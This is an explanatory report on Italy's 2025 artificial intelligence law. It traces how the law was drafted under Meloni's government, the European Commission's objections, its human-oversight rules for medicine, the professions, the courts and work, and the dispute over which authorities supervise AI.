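# Giorgia Meloni's government and Italy's 2025 law on artificial intelligence

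## From the G7 summit with Pope Francis to the vote on the law, 2024 to 2025

Law 132/2025 is Italy's law on artificial intelligence. Parliament passed it on 17 September 2025 and it came into force on 10 October. Its 28 articles set general principles for AI and rules for fields such as health care, work and the courts. They also make two government agencies the supervisors and make it a crime to cause harm by spreading deepfakes. Parliament authorised the government to set much of the detail by decree. The law calls its approach "antropocentrica" (human-centred), meaning that AI should serve people and leave the decisions to them.

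The cabinet that proposed the law is a right-wing coalition. Giorgia Meloni, prime minister since October 2022, leads its largest party, the national-conservative Fratelli d'Italia. Her main partners are the Lega, Matteo Salvini's right-wing populist party, and Forza Italia, the centre-right party that Silvio Berlusconi founded. The three parties together hold a majority in both chambers of parliament, so the opposition had little chance of stopping the bill, and European law was a greater obstacle.

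### The AI Act and the Italian delegation

By the time the Italian parliament took up the bill, the European Union was finishing its own law on the subject, the AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. An EU regulation has direct effect, so it binds companies, courts and officials in every member state from the dates it sets, without needing approval from national parliaments. According to a May 2024 briefing by the Dipartimento per il programma di Governo (2024), an office under Meloni, the EU chose this form because diverging national rules could have split the internal market and left businesses less sure of the law.

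The AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. For high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and the courts, providers must control risks, keep records and build in human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes are mostly subject to disclosure rules. All other uses, such as spam filters and video games, have almost no obligations. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules.

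These duties take effect in stages. The regulation entered into force in August 2024, the bans applied from February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Most of the rest was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

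The AI Act leaves some decisions to member states. They name the authorities that inspect AI systems, set penalties below the Act's ceilings, and decide whether their police may use live facial recognition within the Act's limits. The Act does not cover defence or national security.

Italy chose to fill much of this room by having parliament delegate law-making to the government. Article 76 of the constitution allows this only for a defined subject, for a limited time and with stated criteria. The government then drafts a legislative decree. In the usual procedure, which Utopia Lab's *Analisi Ddl Delegazione UE 2024* (2024) describes for another Italian law, the government sends the draft to the competent committees of both chambers for a non-binding opinion. Once the cabinet adopts the decree, it has the force of law. Because delegation moves the real drafting out of parliament, much of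 the later argument about Law 132/2025 concerns the decrees.

The original bill contained two delegations, one to fit Italian law to the AI Act and one to regulate unlawful uses of AI, each with a term of twelve months. The Senate later added a third, on the data and algorithms that developers use for training.

### Meloni's invitation and Francis's speech

Italy held the 2024 presidency of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. On 26 April Meloni announced that Pope Francis would join the session on AI at the leaders' summit in June. Her cabinet had approved the AI bill three days earlier.

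The statement, which the Italian government's *G7* (2024) reproduces in English, is the clearest account of Meloni's view. She said that many people "with good reason" consider the arrival of AI the greatest anthropological challenge of the time. She saw great opportunities, huge risks and an effect on the global balance of power, and she promised to work for governance that would keep AI "both human-centred and human-controlled". She thought nobody could do this alone and wanted to draw on the best ethical thinking available, naming the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a charter of principles that the Holy See launched in 2020 and that companies can sign. She expected the pope to make a decisive contribution to a "regulatory, ethical and cultural framework". She closed by quoting John Paul II, who told the United Nations in 1979 that political activity "comes from man, is exercised by man and is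 for man".

The quotation fits her politics because it gives people, and specifically governments, authority over technology. Her interest in AI was also industrial. In March 2024 she had already announced public investment of up to one billion euros in the technology.

Francis came to Borgo Egnazia, a resort in Apulia, on 14 June 2024. L'Osservatore Romano's *Pope Francis attends G7 Summit* (2024) describes this as the first time a pope took part in a G7 summit. According to the US Catholic bishops' conference report *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, he read out only part of his text because speaking time was short, but all of it entered the official record. The Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) contains the full text.

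Francis began by describing AI as a tool, and said that people have always used tools both well and badly. Early humans sharpened flint to cut hides and also to kill each other. A knife stays under the control of whoever holds it, he said, but an AI system can adapt to its task and, if designed to, make choices independently of any person to reach a goal. He therefore considered AI a distinct kind of tool, which raised the question of what sort of choice a machine makes.

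His answer rests on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A human being can also decide, which in Francis's sense requires practical judgment about what is at stake, or what Greek philosophers called *phronesis* (practical wisdom). People who govern make such decisions for many others. If machines cannot decide in this sense, handing decisions to them replaces a necessary judgment with a calculation. Francis concluded that decision-making "must always be left to the human person", and that politics must protect a space for human control over the choices AI programs make, because human dignity depends on it.

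Francis applied this first to weapons. He said that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being" and asked governments to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and eventually ban them, starting with a real commitment to more human control.

His other main example was software that some judges use, when considering home confinement, to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. It relies on categories such as type of offence, behaviour in prison, ethnic origin or credit rating, and its forecast can reproduce the prejudices in them. It also cannot account for people changing. Francis worried that using it sometimes gives the machine the last word *de facto*. The example weakens his own remedy, reserving the decision to a human, more than he acknowledged. A judge still signs the order, so the rule would be satisfied on paper even if the software in effect made the decision.

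In the rest of the speech, Francis argued that algorithms are neither objective nor neutral, and that they can examine only what someone has put into numbers. He described generative AI as rearranging existing content without developing new concepts. That description no longer fits the systems of 2026, but his political argument does not depend on it. He held that every technology arranges power in some way and reflects the worldview of the people who made it. Since people in a plural world will not agree on a single ranking of values, he proposed shared principles, as in the Rome Call, and the "algor-ethics" that he had promoted for some years. He thought principles alone were not enough, so he also called for "healthy politics" directed at the common good, and said that politics must create the conditions in which people can use AI well.

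The leaders' commitments were more modest. In their communiqué, they promised an action plan on AI in the world of work and a "brand" to support the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which dated from Japan's presidency in 2023. They recognised the need for a framework for the responsible use of military AI but did not take up the ban on autonomous weapons.

### Influence or shared vocabulary

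The bill came before the speech, so the speech cannot have inspired it. Article 1 of the mid-May 2024 text (Italian government, 2024) already promised a correct, transparent and responsible use of AI "in una dimensione antropocentrica", and parliament never changed those words. The adjective need not have come from the Vatican, since the Italian version of the AI Act also uses it to describe the AI that the EU wants to promote.

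A better case for Catholic influence rests on the role of Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. Fortune Italia's *La fabbrica (AI) di San Pietro* calls him a key figure on AI for both the Vatican and Italy. He led the foundation that Francis set up to promote the Rome Call, and he sat on both government commissions whose work went into the bill. One prepared the national AI strategy for Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation. The other studied AI in publishing and the news under Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for information, and Benanti chaired it from January 2024.

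Both undersecretaries have confirmed that the commissions influenced the bill. Butti told Astorri, in *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, that much of the strategy committee's work ended up in it. Barachini, in a video by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, said the same of the publishing commission's report, which he said covered copyright, transparency about AI-made content, and a new crime of deepfakes. Benanti described a commission's work to Fortune Italia as "prepolitical", meaning that the experts only analysed what was happening and politicians made the decisions.

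The sources show that a Vatican adviser was involved in the process. The provisions they trace to his commission are fairly technical, such as the right of copyright holders to keep their works out of AI training, and watermarks on AI-made content. The Senate removed the watermarking rule after the European Commission objected. None of the sources shows that the adviser or the Holy See wrote the clauses on human decision.

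The law does not follow Francis on weapons, the subject on which he was most specific. Article 6 excludes the national defence activities of the armed forces and the work of the intelligence services from the law's scope, and requires only that they respect constitutional rights and the democratic process. The opposition Five Star Movement proposed a ban on AI for warfare and offensive weapons, but the majority did not adopt it.

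### The European Commission's opinion

The bill reached the Senate on 20 May 2024, the day before EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. The government had written the bill to accompany a regulation that was not yet law, and the two texts did not match.

A 2015 EU directive requires member states to notify the Commission of draft technical rules and to wait before adopting them. Italy submitted the bill on 2 August 2024. The Commission replied with a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814, dated 5 November in the Senate's papers and 4 November by some legal scholars. Hermes Center (2025), a digital-rights group, noted that the public learned of the opinion from the papers of the Senate's committee on EU affairs. On 20 November, that committee still found no conflict between the bill and EU law. A week later, it listed the Commission's points and consented to the amendments on condition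 that those points were respected.

In *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"* (2025), Burelli took the formal opinion to cover only two provisions, the preference for Italian data centres and the labelling of AI content, because only these counted as technical rules. The committee's list, in the Italian Senate's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), is much longer. The table uses that list and the bill's original article numbers.

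| Provision of the 2024 bill | What the Commission asked | What parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 1, purpose | Mention the AI Act expressly | Now requires reading the law in conformity with the AI Act |
| Art. 2, definitions | Refer to the AI Act's definitions instead of writing different ones | Replaced its definitions of AI systems and models with references |
| Art. 5, public purchasing | Clarify "critical" data and limit it to national security interests | Wrote "strategic" data; buyers "may" prefer data centres in Italy, where the bill had said they should |
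| Art. 7, patients | Limit the duty to inform to the fact that AI is in use | Dropped the duty to explain the benefits and the decision logic |
| Art. 12, professions | Remove limits on AI that is not high-risk | Softened the wording; AI still serves only for supporting tasks |
| Art. 14, courts | Align with the AI Act, which does not confine AI to office work and legal research | Dropped the closed list of uses; reserved decisions on law, facts and evidence to the judge |
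| Arts. 18 and 22, authorities | Guarantee the independence that EU law requires of data protection bodies in sensitive fields such as policing | Kept the two government agencies |
| Art. 22, unlawful uses | Remember that the AI Act already has rules on penalties | Kept the delegation |
| Art. 23, labels and video platforms | Avoid overlap with the AI Act's transparency duties, and do not exceed them | Deleted the article |

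Most of these requests rest on one legal doctrine. Since the *Variola* judgment of 1973, the EU's Court of Justice has forbidden member states to copy a regiulation into national law, because the copy obscures the rule's EU origin and allows national interpretations to diverge. Adding stricter duties is a further problem, which lawyers call gold-plating. For example, the bill would have required a visible "IA" mark at the beginning and end of a broadcast. The AI Act requires disclosure without prescribing such a mark, so broadcasters would have faced a different rule in Italy than elsewhere.

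Assessments of parliament's changes to the bill differ. Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, found that parliament had broadly accepted the Commission's remarks. The law firm ADVANT Nctm thought the Senate had resolved only the problems with the definitions, and not those with the choice of authorities or the burdens on health care, the professions and the courts. The amended text supports Agrati's view on patients and the courts, and the law firm's view on the authorities. On the professions, changing "permitted for" to "aimed at" looks like a minor concession.

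Agrati had a larger doubt that no amendment could resolve. The AI Act regulates all sectors by level of risk, while the Italian law regulates sector by sector. Agrati thought an official who found a conflict between the two would probably apply the Italian text, because it was closer to hand, and that only a lawsuit would correct the mistake. Burelli went further, arguing that the bill would be superfluous even without its defects and that its purpose seemed mainly political. Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* observed that the simplest way to avoid duplication would have been to withdraw the bill.

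In reply, Butti told Alfieri in *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali* that the AI Act regulates technical procedures and risk assessment without going into ethical questions in detail, while the Italian law adds a framework suited to Italian research, small firms and public services. He also cited defence and security, which lie beyond the EU's powers, but this point is weak because Article 6 mostly exempts those fields. The government's case is stronger on the rules for professionals and judges. The AI Act largely covers AI systems and those who supply or deploy them, whereas a lawyer's duties to a client and the question of who may decide a lawsuit are in large part national matters. As a safeguard, Parliament also specified in Article 3 that the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. A court may one day have to decide how that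 clause fits with the sector rules.

### Three readings and a claim to be first

Both chambers of the Italian parliament must approve the same text. The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025, with the Commission's objections partly met. The Senate's justice committee had asked to remove the criminal provisions and examine them separately, and its EU affairs committee had asked to cut the delegation from twelve months to three, to meet the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025. Both requests failed. Parliament finished the law itself six weeks after that deadline.

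The Chamber of Deputies approved an amended version on 25 June by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions (Partito Democratico, *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The Partito Democratico, the largest centre-left party, voted against. The Italian Senate's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) shows the two chambers' versions side by side. The deputies deleted a rule that public bodies' AI systems must run on servers in Italy, which was hard to reconcile with the free movement of data in the EU. They added protection of democratic debate against unlawful interference, and removed the requirement for ethics committee approval to use health data in AI research.

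These changes sent the bill back to the Senate, which passed it on 17 September 2025 by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions. The Italian Senate's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025) records differing views on EU rules within the majority. The Lega's Germanà welcomed a national framework that could interact with the AI Act "without passively enduring it", while Forza Italia's speaker complained that European rules held back competition. Both were voting for a text that parliament had spent months aligning with those rules.

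Opposition senators mostly thought the law did too little. Basso, of the Partito Democratico, said it was already outdated and created crimes when the country needed rights, rules and incentives. Camusso, of the same party, said it lacked a serious plan to train workers. Nave, of the Five Star Movement, objected that it didn't give citizens adequate means to understand and contest automated decisions. Spagnolli, from the group for the autonomous regions, retold Plato's myth about the invention of writing and warned that people might stop thinking for themselves. He considered the bill's provisions against that danger a bit of bureaucratic homework. Critics outside parliament said the real rules would come only with the decrees. Butti rejected the charge of vagueness and pointed to the investment fund and the two agencies, which were already at work.

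The government presents the law as a European first. In *Butti*, an interview with the undersecretary, Da Rold describes Italy as the first EU country with a national law "fully aligned" with the AI Act. *Il ddl AI è legge* (Resta and Riccio, 2025) more cautiously describes a law that aspires to be the first comprehensive national one. This description is sound. The AI Act was already binding in Italy, and Denmark had passed a narrower act in May 2025 to name its supervisors under it, but Italy was first to combine general principles, sector rules, supervision and criminal law in one national statute. The claim of full alignment is harder to defend, since Agrati, writing in July on a text that the Senate then passed unchanged, still thought the Commission might open infringement proceedings.

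## What human oversight means in Law 132/2025

Law 132/2025 does not define "human-centred", the term Article 1 applies to the use of AI, but Article 3 gives part of its meaning. Anyone who develops or applies AI must respect people's autonomy and power to decide, prevent harm, keep the technology understandable, and ensure human oversight and intervention. In the government's impact analysis of the bill, quoted in Burelli's *Principi e finalità della legge italiana* (2026), the principle means putting human self-determination at the centre of every activity involving AI. Article 1 also aims to seize the opportunities of AI, which in the analysis means making Italy more competitive.

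In practice the principle combines three demands: a person must be able to intervene, for example by correcting a system's output or switching it off; a person must make the decision; and the people concerned must know that AI is in use. A use of AI can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. Users can switch off a spam filter, but no person decides how it sorts each message. A judge who signs an AI-written ruling without reading it has formally made the decision but has not intervened. A patient may know that software analysed their scan but have no influence on the result.

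### Comparison with the AI Act and the GDPR

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article applies only to high-risk systems and does not require a person to make each decision.

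As Galgani recounts in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"* (2026), EU governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to the delay the Commission had proposed, so these duties will start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, Italian doctors, officials and judges must make the decisions themselves while using systems that do not yet have to be designed for effective oversight.

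Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that provide safeguards. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

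Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to avoid the article by adding a human signature. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the court held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Law 132/2025 names the person who must decide but has no comparable test for whether that person really made the decision.

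### The sector rules in practice

The text that the Italian Senate approved in September 2025 treats each field differently.

| Field | Who decides | Who must be able to know about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (Art. 7) | Doctors, on prevention, diagnosis, care and choice of treatment | Patients have a right to know that AI is in use |
| Work (Art. 11) | No rule | Workers, in the cases set by an earlier decree |
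| Professions (Art. 13) | AI serves only for supporting tasks, and human intellectual work must prevail | Clients, in clear, simple and exhaustive language |
| Public administration (Art. 14) | A person, who alone is responsible for the decision | People affected must be able to learn how the AI works and trace its use |
| Courts (Art. 15) | The judge, on law, facts, evidence and rulings | No rule |

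None of these articles contains a penalty. The consequences of a breach come from other laws and vary from one profession to the next.

A doctor might order no further tests because hospital software rates a patient's cancer risk as low. Article 7 forbids leaving the decision to the software, but it allows the doctor to agree with the software without recording an independent reason. The patient has a right to learn that AI was involved, but the article does not specify who must tell them, or when. Parliament removed a wider duty to explain from the bill, but some summaries of the law still describe it, including Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025).

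If the patient is harmed, the ordinary law of medical negligence still applies. Article 7 makes it harder for a doctor to blame the software, but does not protect one who overrides a score that turns out to be right. The profession seems to value the article mainly because it confirms doctors' authority. FNOMCeO's *Comunicazione n. 92*, a circular from the national federation of doctors' and dentists' orders, presented it under the heading "medical act". The article mentions only the medical profession, so it leaves open what happens when a nurse uses a similar score to decide who sees a doctor first.

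Article 13 requires human intellectual work to prevail, so read literally, it forbids a lawyer from filing a brief that a machine mostly wrote. But it doesn't say how to measure whether human work prevails. A lawyer might use AI to generate nine pages out of ten and spend two days checking and reworking the argument, or type every word of a brief whose reasoning came from a chatbot. Galgani finds the rule "purely declaratory" for this reason. She thinks it only restates that lawyers answer for everything they file, however much of the text a machine produced.

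The duty to inform the client is more definite, and the national bar council issued a model notice for it on 13 October 2025, three days after the law took effect. But the duty does not extend to the court or the other side, and Galgani points out that the law sets no penalty for failing to inform the client. She expects most breaches to go unnoticed unless the brief contains a glaring error.

Courts have dealt with several such errors under rules that predate the law. Article 96 of the code of civil procedure allows them to penalise litigation conducted in bad faith or with gross negligence. La Nuova Procedura Civile (2025), a legal journal, reports that the court of Latina applied it to a poor and largely irrelevant filing written with AI. On 25 September 2025, the court of Rome did not apply it in a case where the lawyer had declared using AI. That ruling came two weeks before Law 132/2025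 took effect, so the court cannot have been applying Article 13.

Courts continued to impose penalties on the same basis in 2026. According to training slides from the Turin bar (Ordine degli Avvocati di Torino), the court of Siracusa applied Article 96 on 20 February after a lawyer in a sublease dispute cited four rulings of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, without checking them. The slides also describe an administrative court that sent its judgment to the local bar for disciplinary action. A week after the Siracusa ruling, the Court of Cassation declared a criminal appeal inadmissible, partly because its citations were probably AI hallucinations. Galgani quotes the court's finding that the cited rulings did not contain the principles the lawyer attributed to them. The appellant had to pay 3,000 euros.

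In all these cases the courts objected to careless work. None of the penalties depended on how much of the text a machine had written or what the client knew. Article 13 may even encourage lawyers to use AI. Giancone, in *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non costituiscono prove in giudizio* (2026), reads it as expressly legitimising professional use. She discusses a Ferrara case in which the court refused to treat a conversation with ChatGPT as evidence.

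Suppose a model sorts thousands of benefit applications and an official signs all the refusals at once. Article 14 allows AI only as a support and makes the person solely responsible, so the model may not issue the refusals, and the official is formally their author. But the article sets no minimum time for reviewing each file and no limit on how many refusals one official may sign.

Galgani cites a stricter reading by Carloni, a scholar of administrative law. Carloni argues that if officials must truly control each decision, Article 14 goes well beyond keeping a "human in the loop" and in effect rules out any significant use of AI in decisions about particular people, because AI's advantages are speed and volume. But Article 14 also directs public bodies to use AI to shorten procedures and provide more services. Offices save little time if they follow the strict reading, though a looser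 one requires little of the officials who are supposed to be in control.

An applicant who wants to challenge the refusal has better options outside Law 132/2025. Italian law requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, and an administrative court can annul a refusal if the reasons are inadequate. In 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, also held that someone in the administration must be able to check an algorithm's decision and confirm or reject it. If the official's signature is a formality, the applicant can also invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, can impose fines.

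Article 15 reserves the assessment of facts and evidence to the "magistrato", a term that covers both judges and prosecutors. A judge who adopts an AI summary of the evidence is adopting an assessment, because the software has already selected what matters. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which Galgani discusses, software that only transcribes a hearing stays outside the high-risk class, but software that summarises or picks out the main arguments takes on features of judging.

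Scholars disagree about what Article 15 allows. Grimaldi, whom Galgani cites, sees an absolute ban on AI in the core of judicial work. Galgani rejects this as utopian. She approves of parliament's decision to drop the closed list of permitted uses, since she thinks nobody can reliably separate supporting tasks from deciding, and a strict ban would only lead judges to hide their use of AI. She worries that judges may not be able to supervise AI at all. Experiments show that people sometimes rely too much on algorithmic advice and sometimes distrust it without good cause, and she sees no reason to think judges do better. She therefore favours training and specialised bodies that test systems before and during use. She also wants the Consiglio superiore della magistratura (CSM), the judiciary's self-governing council, to have a say, whereas Article 15 gives the justice ministry the power to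 authorise AI in the ordinary courts.

The CSM has meanwhile issued its own recommendations, dated 8 October 2025. Sanlorenzo, in *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), explains that they exclude unauthorised AI from strictly judicial work but accept it for tasks such as summarising legal scholarship, drafting standard orders in simple serial cases, and checking anonymised documents in the file, mostly accounts. Her examples do not include summarising contested evidence. The CSM updated the recommendations on 22 July 2026, according to *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato* (2026).

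Under the AI law, judges face a clearer threat of punishment than doctors or lawyers. Disciplinary offences for magistrates form a closed list, and Sanlorenzo finds several that could fit. One is improperly entrusting their duties to "others", which she thinks can include software. Another is issuing a ruling without real reasons. A third is a serious breach of law through inexcusable negligence, and she argues that violating Article 15 may by itself be enough for disciplinary action. A correct ruling is not necessarily a defence, because discipline concerns the judge's conduct.

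As of May 2026, the CSM's disciplinary judges had not ruled on AI, but their decisions on copy-and-paste rulings suggest how they might proceed. They have accepted copied text in descriptive passages, especially when the source was stated, and have punished copying when the judge's own reasoning was missing. By that standard, judges could use an AI summary they had checked to recount what witnesses said, but would have to decide for themselves whom to believe. Even if a judge were disciplined, the losing party would still have to appeal.

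### Workers

Article 11 requires AI used at work to be safe, reliable and transparent, and to respect human dignity. It also bans discrimination. It is weaker than the rules for doctors and judges because it does not require a human to decide whom to hire or dismiss.

The law's duty to inform workers refers to a 1997 decree, which Meloni's government narrowed in 2023 to cover only fully automated decision and monitoring systems. An employer that has a manager approve each shift plan to meet the requirement for a human decision could therefore argue that it no longer has to tell workers about the software behind the plan.

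One of the Partito Democratico's main objections to the bill was its lack of protection for workers. In its June 2025 dossier, the party called that protection "completely absent" and warned that the bill's general principles could have no practical effect. Casu, who presented the opposition's case in the Chamber, said AI must not be used to replace work, and called for training in schools and workplaces. Ascani, a vice-president of the Chamber, complained that the bill did nothing to use AI to prevent fatal accidents at work. In the same dossier, however, the party takes credit for an amendment against obligations beyond EU rules, arguing that they would slow development. That restraint was unnecessary where workers' rights were concerned, because Article 2 of the AI Act expressly lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

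The government later used this freedom in Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, in force since 23 October. The decree bars AI from deciding whom to hire, punish or dismiss, according to Zazoom's *L'intelligenza artificiale non può decidere chi assumere sanzionare o licenziare* (2026), a summary of an article in the newspaper Linkiesta. NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull'uso illegittimo dell'AI* adds that sanctions based on an unlawful use of AI are void. Employers must inform staff about systems that affect decisions, and an employee can ask how much the AI influenced the outcome.

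In Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026), the transport union FAST Confsal said that software assigns shifts, distributes workloads, reads vehicle and equipment data and suggests performance ratings, often in a legal grey area. The union says the algorithm can support decisions but not make them.

A separate draft decree on platform work, such as food delivery, takes the same approach. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro* reported in July 2026 that, under the draft, only a human could suspend or end a worker's contract or close their account. A decision made any other way would be void, and workers could obtain a written explanation of automated decisions within 15 days.

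These rules address much of the objection about individual decisions, but not the one about jobs that disappear because a company no longer needs them.

### Children and authors

The law also applies the human-centred principle outside the professions. Article 4 requires parental consent before a child under 14 can use AI technologies and before anyone processes the resulting personal data. Minors aged 14 to 17 can consent to the processing themselves if the information about it is easy to find and understand. Italy already used 14 as the age of consent to data processing by online services, so only the requirement of consent to access is new. The article does not specify how providers should check a user's age, or whether "AI technologies" include a search engine or a video game.

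Article 25 inserts the word "human" into the 1941 copyright law, so a work without a human author has no copyright. Copyright protects a work made with the help of AI only if it results from the author's own intellectual work. Cleary Gottlieb describes the necessary contribution as "substantial", but the law contains no such threshold. A novelist who rewrites an AI draft probably qualifies, while someone who types one sentence and keeps the first image probably does not. Courts will have to decide the cases in between.

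### The "no new obligations" clause

If read broadly, Article 3(5), which rules out obligations beyond those in the AI Act, would cancel much of the rest of the law. The AI Act does not require human work to prevail in a lawyer's brief, and its oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Cleary Gottlieb's analysis reports that the law adds no obligations, but later that the sector rules impose additional requirements whatever the risk class.

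On the narrower reading, the clause protects the companies that develop and supply AI, while the sector rules bind doctors, judges and officials as users. A parliamentary paper of December 2025, which Burelli quotes in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana* (2026), supports this reading. It describes the law as setting principles and allocating powers, without adding compliance requirements for providers and models. Article 3(5) also fits, since it mentions systems and models but not the people who use them.

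This reading has two weaknesses. The AI Act regulates organisations that use AI as well as those that supply it, so it can also apply to a hospital or a public office. The duty to obtain parental consent under Article 4 would in practice fall largely on providers, and a chatbot company could argue that Article 3(5) frees it from any consent duty that goes beyond data protection law.

Loose drafting makes the dispute harder to settle. Burelli notes that the law sometimes uses the term "AI models" and sometimes "general-purpose AI models", but its definition covers only general-purpose models. Its broad definition of "data" also matches neither the AI Act nor the GDPR. Her more practical concern is that, because Article 1 repeats aims already in the AI Act, people may think their protection comes from an Italian law and not realise that they can invoke the EU regulation against a conflicting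 Italian rule.

Critics conclude that the principles are largely declaratory, and they are right about some articles. Article 13 has so far added little to the duties lawyers already had, and Article 7 mostly confirms what negligence law implied. The counterargument is that the rules bind the people who use AI. It is strongest for judges, because Article 15 can support disciplinary charges, and fairly strong for officials, because a court can annul their decisions. Burelli also sees Article 1 as a guide for interpreting later rules, including the government's decrees. Those decrees can matter a great deal. In employment, the 2025 law did not even reserve the decision to a person, but since October 2026 a worker can have a sanction declared void.

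## Who supervises AI in Italy, and what the state pays for

Article 20 of Law 132/2025 gives most of the supervision of AI systems to two government agencies. AgID, the agency for digital administration, is the notifying authority, so it approves and monitors the outside bodies that must check some high-risk systems before they are sold. ACN, the cybersecurity agency, is the market surveillance authority, so it inspects AI systems and imposes penalties. It is also Italy's contact point with the EU.

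Banca d'Italia (the central bank), CONSOB (the stock market regulator) and IVASS (the insurance supervisor) each have a role in their own field. The Garante and the communications regulator AGCOM keep their existing powers. A coordination committee in the prime minister's office brings together the directors of the two agencies and the head of the government's digital department. The three financial supervisors attend when a matter concerns them, but the Garante and AGCOM have no seat.

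Legislative Decree 179/2026 added the details. The table applies them to some typical cases, following the government's explanatory report on the draft decree, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026).

| Case | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Software that screens job applicants | ACN |
| A bank's credit scoring | Banca d'Italia |
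| Pricing of life and health insurance | IVASS |
| A bank's customer service chatbot | ACN, in cooperation with the financial supervisors |
| High-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts | Garante |
| AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device | ACN, jointly with the authority for that product |
| A body that certifies high-risk systems | AgID |
| A general-purpose AI model | The European Commission's AI Office |

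CONSOB has no high-risk systems to supervise for now, because the AI Act's list for finance covers only credit scoring, life insurance and health insurance. Under data protection law, the Garante can also investigate any of these systems that process personal data.

### The dispute over independence

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The GDPR is stricter. It requires data protection authorities to act with "complete independence" and forbids them to take instructions. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice, interpreting the same phrase in an earlier directive, held that even the risk of political influence on such an authority is unlawful. Article 74(8) of the AI Act applies this stricter standard to high-risk AI in policing, migration, the courts and elections, where the supervisor must be a data protection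 authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions.

AgID and ACN are both close to the government. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss ACN's director general, and the prime minister or a delegated member of the government directs AgID. The law that the Italian Senate approved in September 2025 adds more ties. Under Article 19, the prime minister's office writes the national AI strategy in agreement with both agencies. Article 20 makes AgID responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing certification. Article 23 puts ACN representatives on the governing bodies of public funds that invest in AI companies, so ACN may have to inspect a company in which one of those funds owns shares. Article 6 exempts ACN's use of AI to protect national security in cyberspace.

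Critics conclude that ACN will struggle to act against a ministry, or against a company that the government supports. The European Commission, in its 2024 opinion, and the law firm ADVANT Nctm raised similar concerns, and the opposition also wanted an independent authority. The Garante had offered itself as an alternative in March 2024, before the cabinet approved the bill. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote to parliament and the government that it already had the expertise and independence that the AI Act called for. Parliament elects the Garante's four members, and the government cannot dismiss them.

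The government defended its choice mainly on practical grounds. Butti stressed that both agencies were already at work, whereas a new authority would have needed staff and money when the government had ruled out new spending. The wording of Article 70 also helps the government's case, because it regulates how authorities use their powers but not who may appoint their directors.

Decree 179 resolved the part of the dispute on which EU law was clearest. It made the Garante a market surveillance authority for the sensitive uses, a role that the 2025 law had not expressly given it. The role is limited to the tasks in Article 74(8) of the AI Act, as the Garante noted in its opinion on the draft (Garante Privacy, 2026). Software that screens job applicants, grades students or assesses benefit claims can also violate fundamental rights, but ACN supervises it. The AI Act appears to allow this as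 long as ACN is impartial in practice, which will depend on how it treats public bodies and companies with state investors.

Other member states have also chosen bodies close to the government. Spain created an AI supervision agency attached to its digital ministry, and Denmark chose its Agency for Digital Government. The German government chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, while Luxembourg's government proposed the data protection authority as the main supervisor. Italy's choice of a cybersecurity agency is less obvious, because much of the AI Act concerns discrimination and other harms that have little to do with security.

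### Inspections and fines

The cabinet gave the draft of Decree 179 preliminary approval on 10 June 2026 and sent it to the Senate on 3 July as Government Act 421. The government asked parliament to start work urgently, although the Garante, the two agencies and the joint conference of the state, regions and local authorities had not yet given their opinions. According to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, the decree appeared in the official gazette on 8 October. The government met parliament's deadline with only a few days to spare. The AI Act's deadline for national rules on penalties had passed fourteen months earlier, and for the most part ACN had been a supervisor since then without a procedure for imposing fines.

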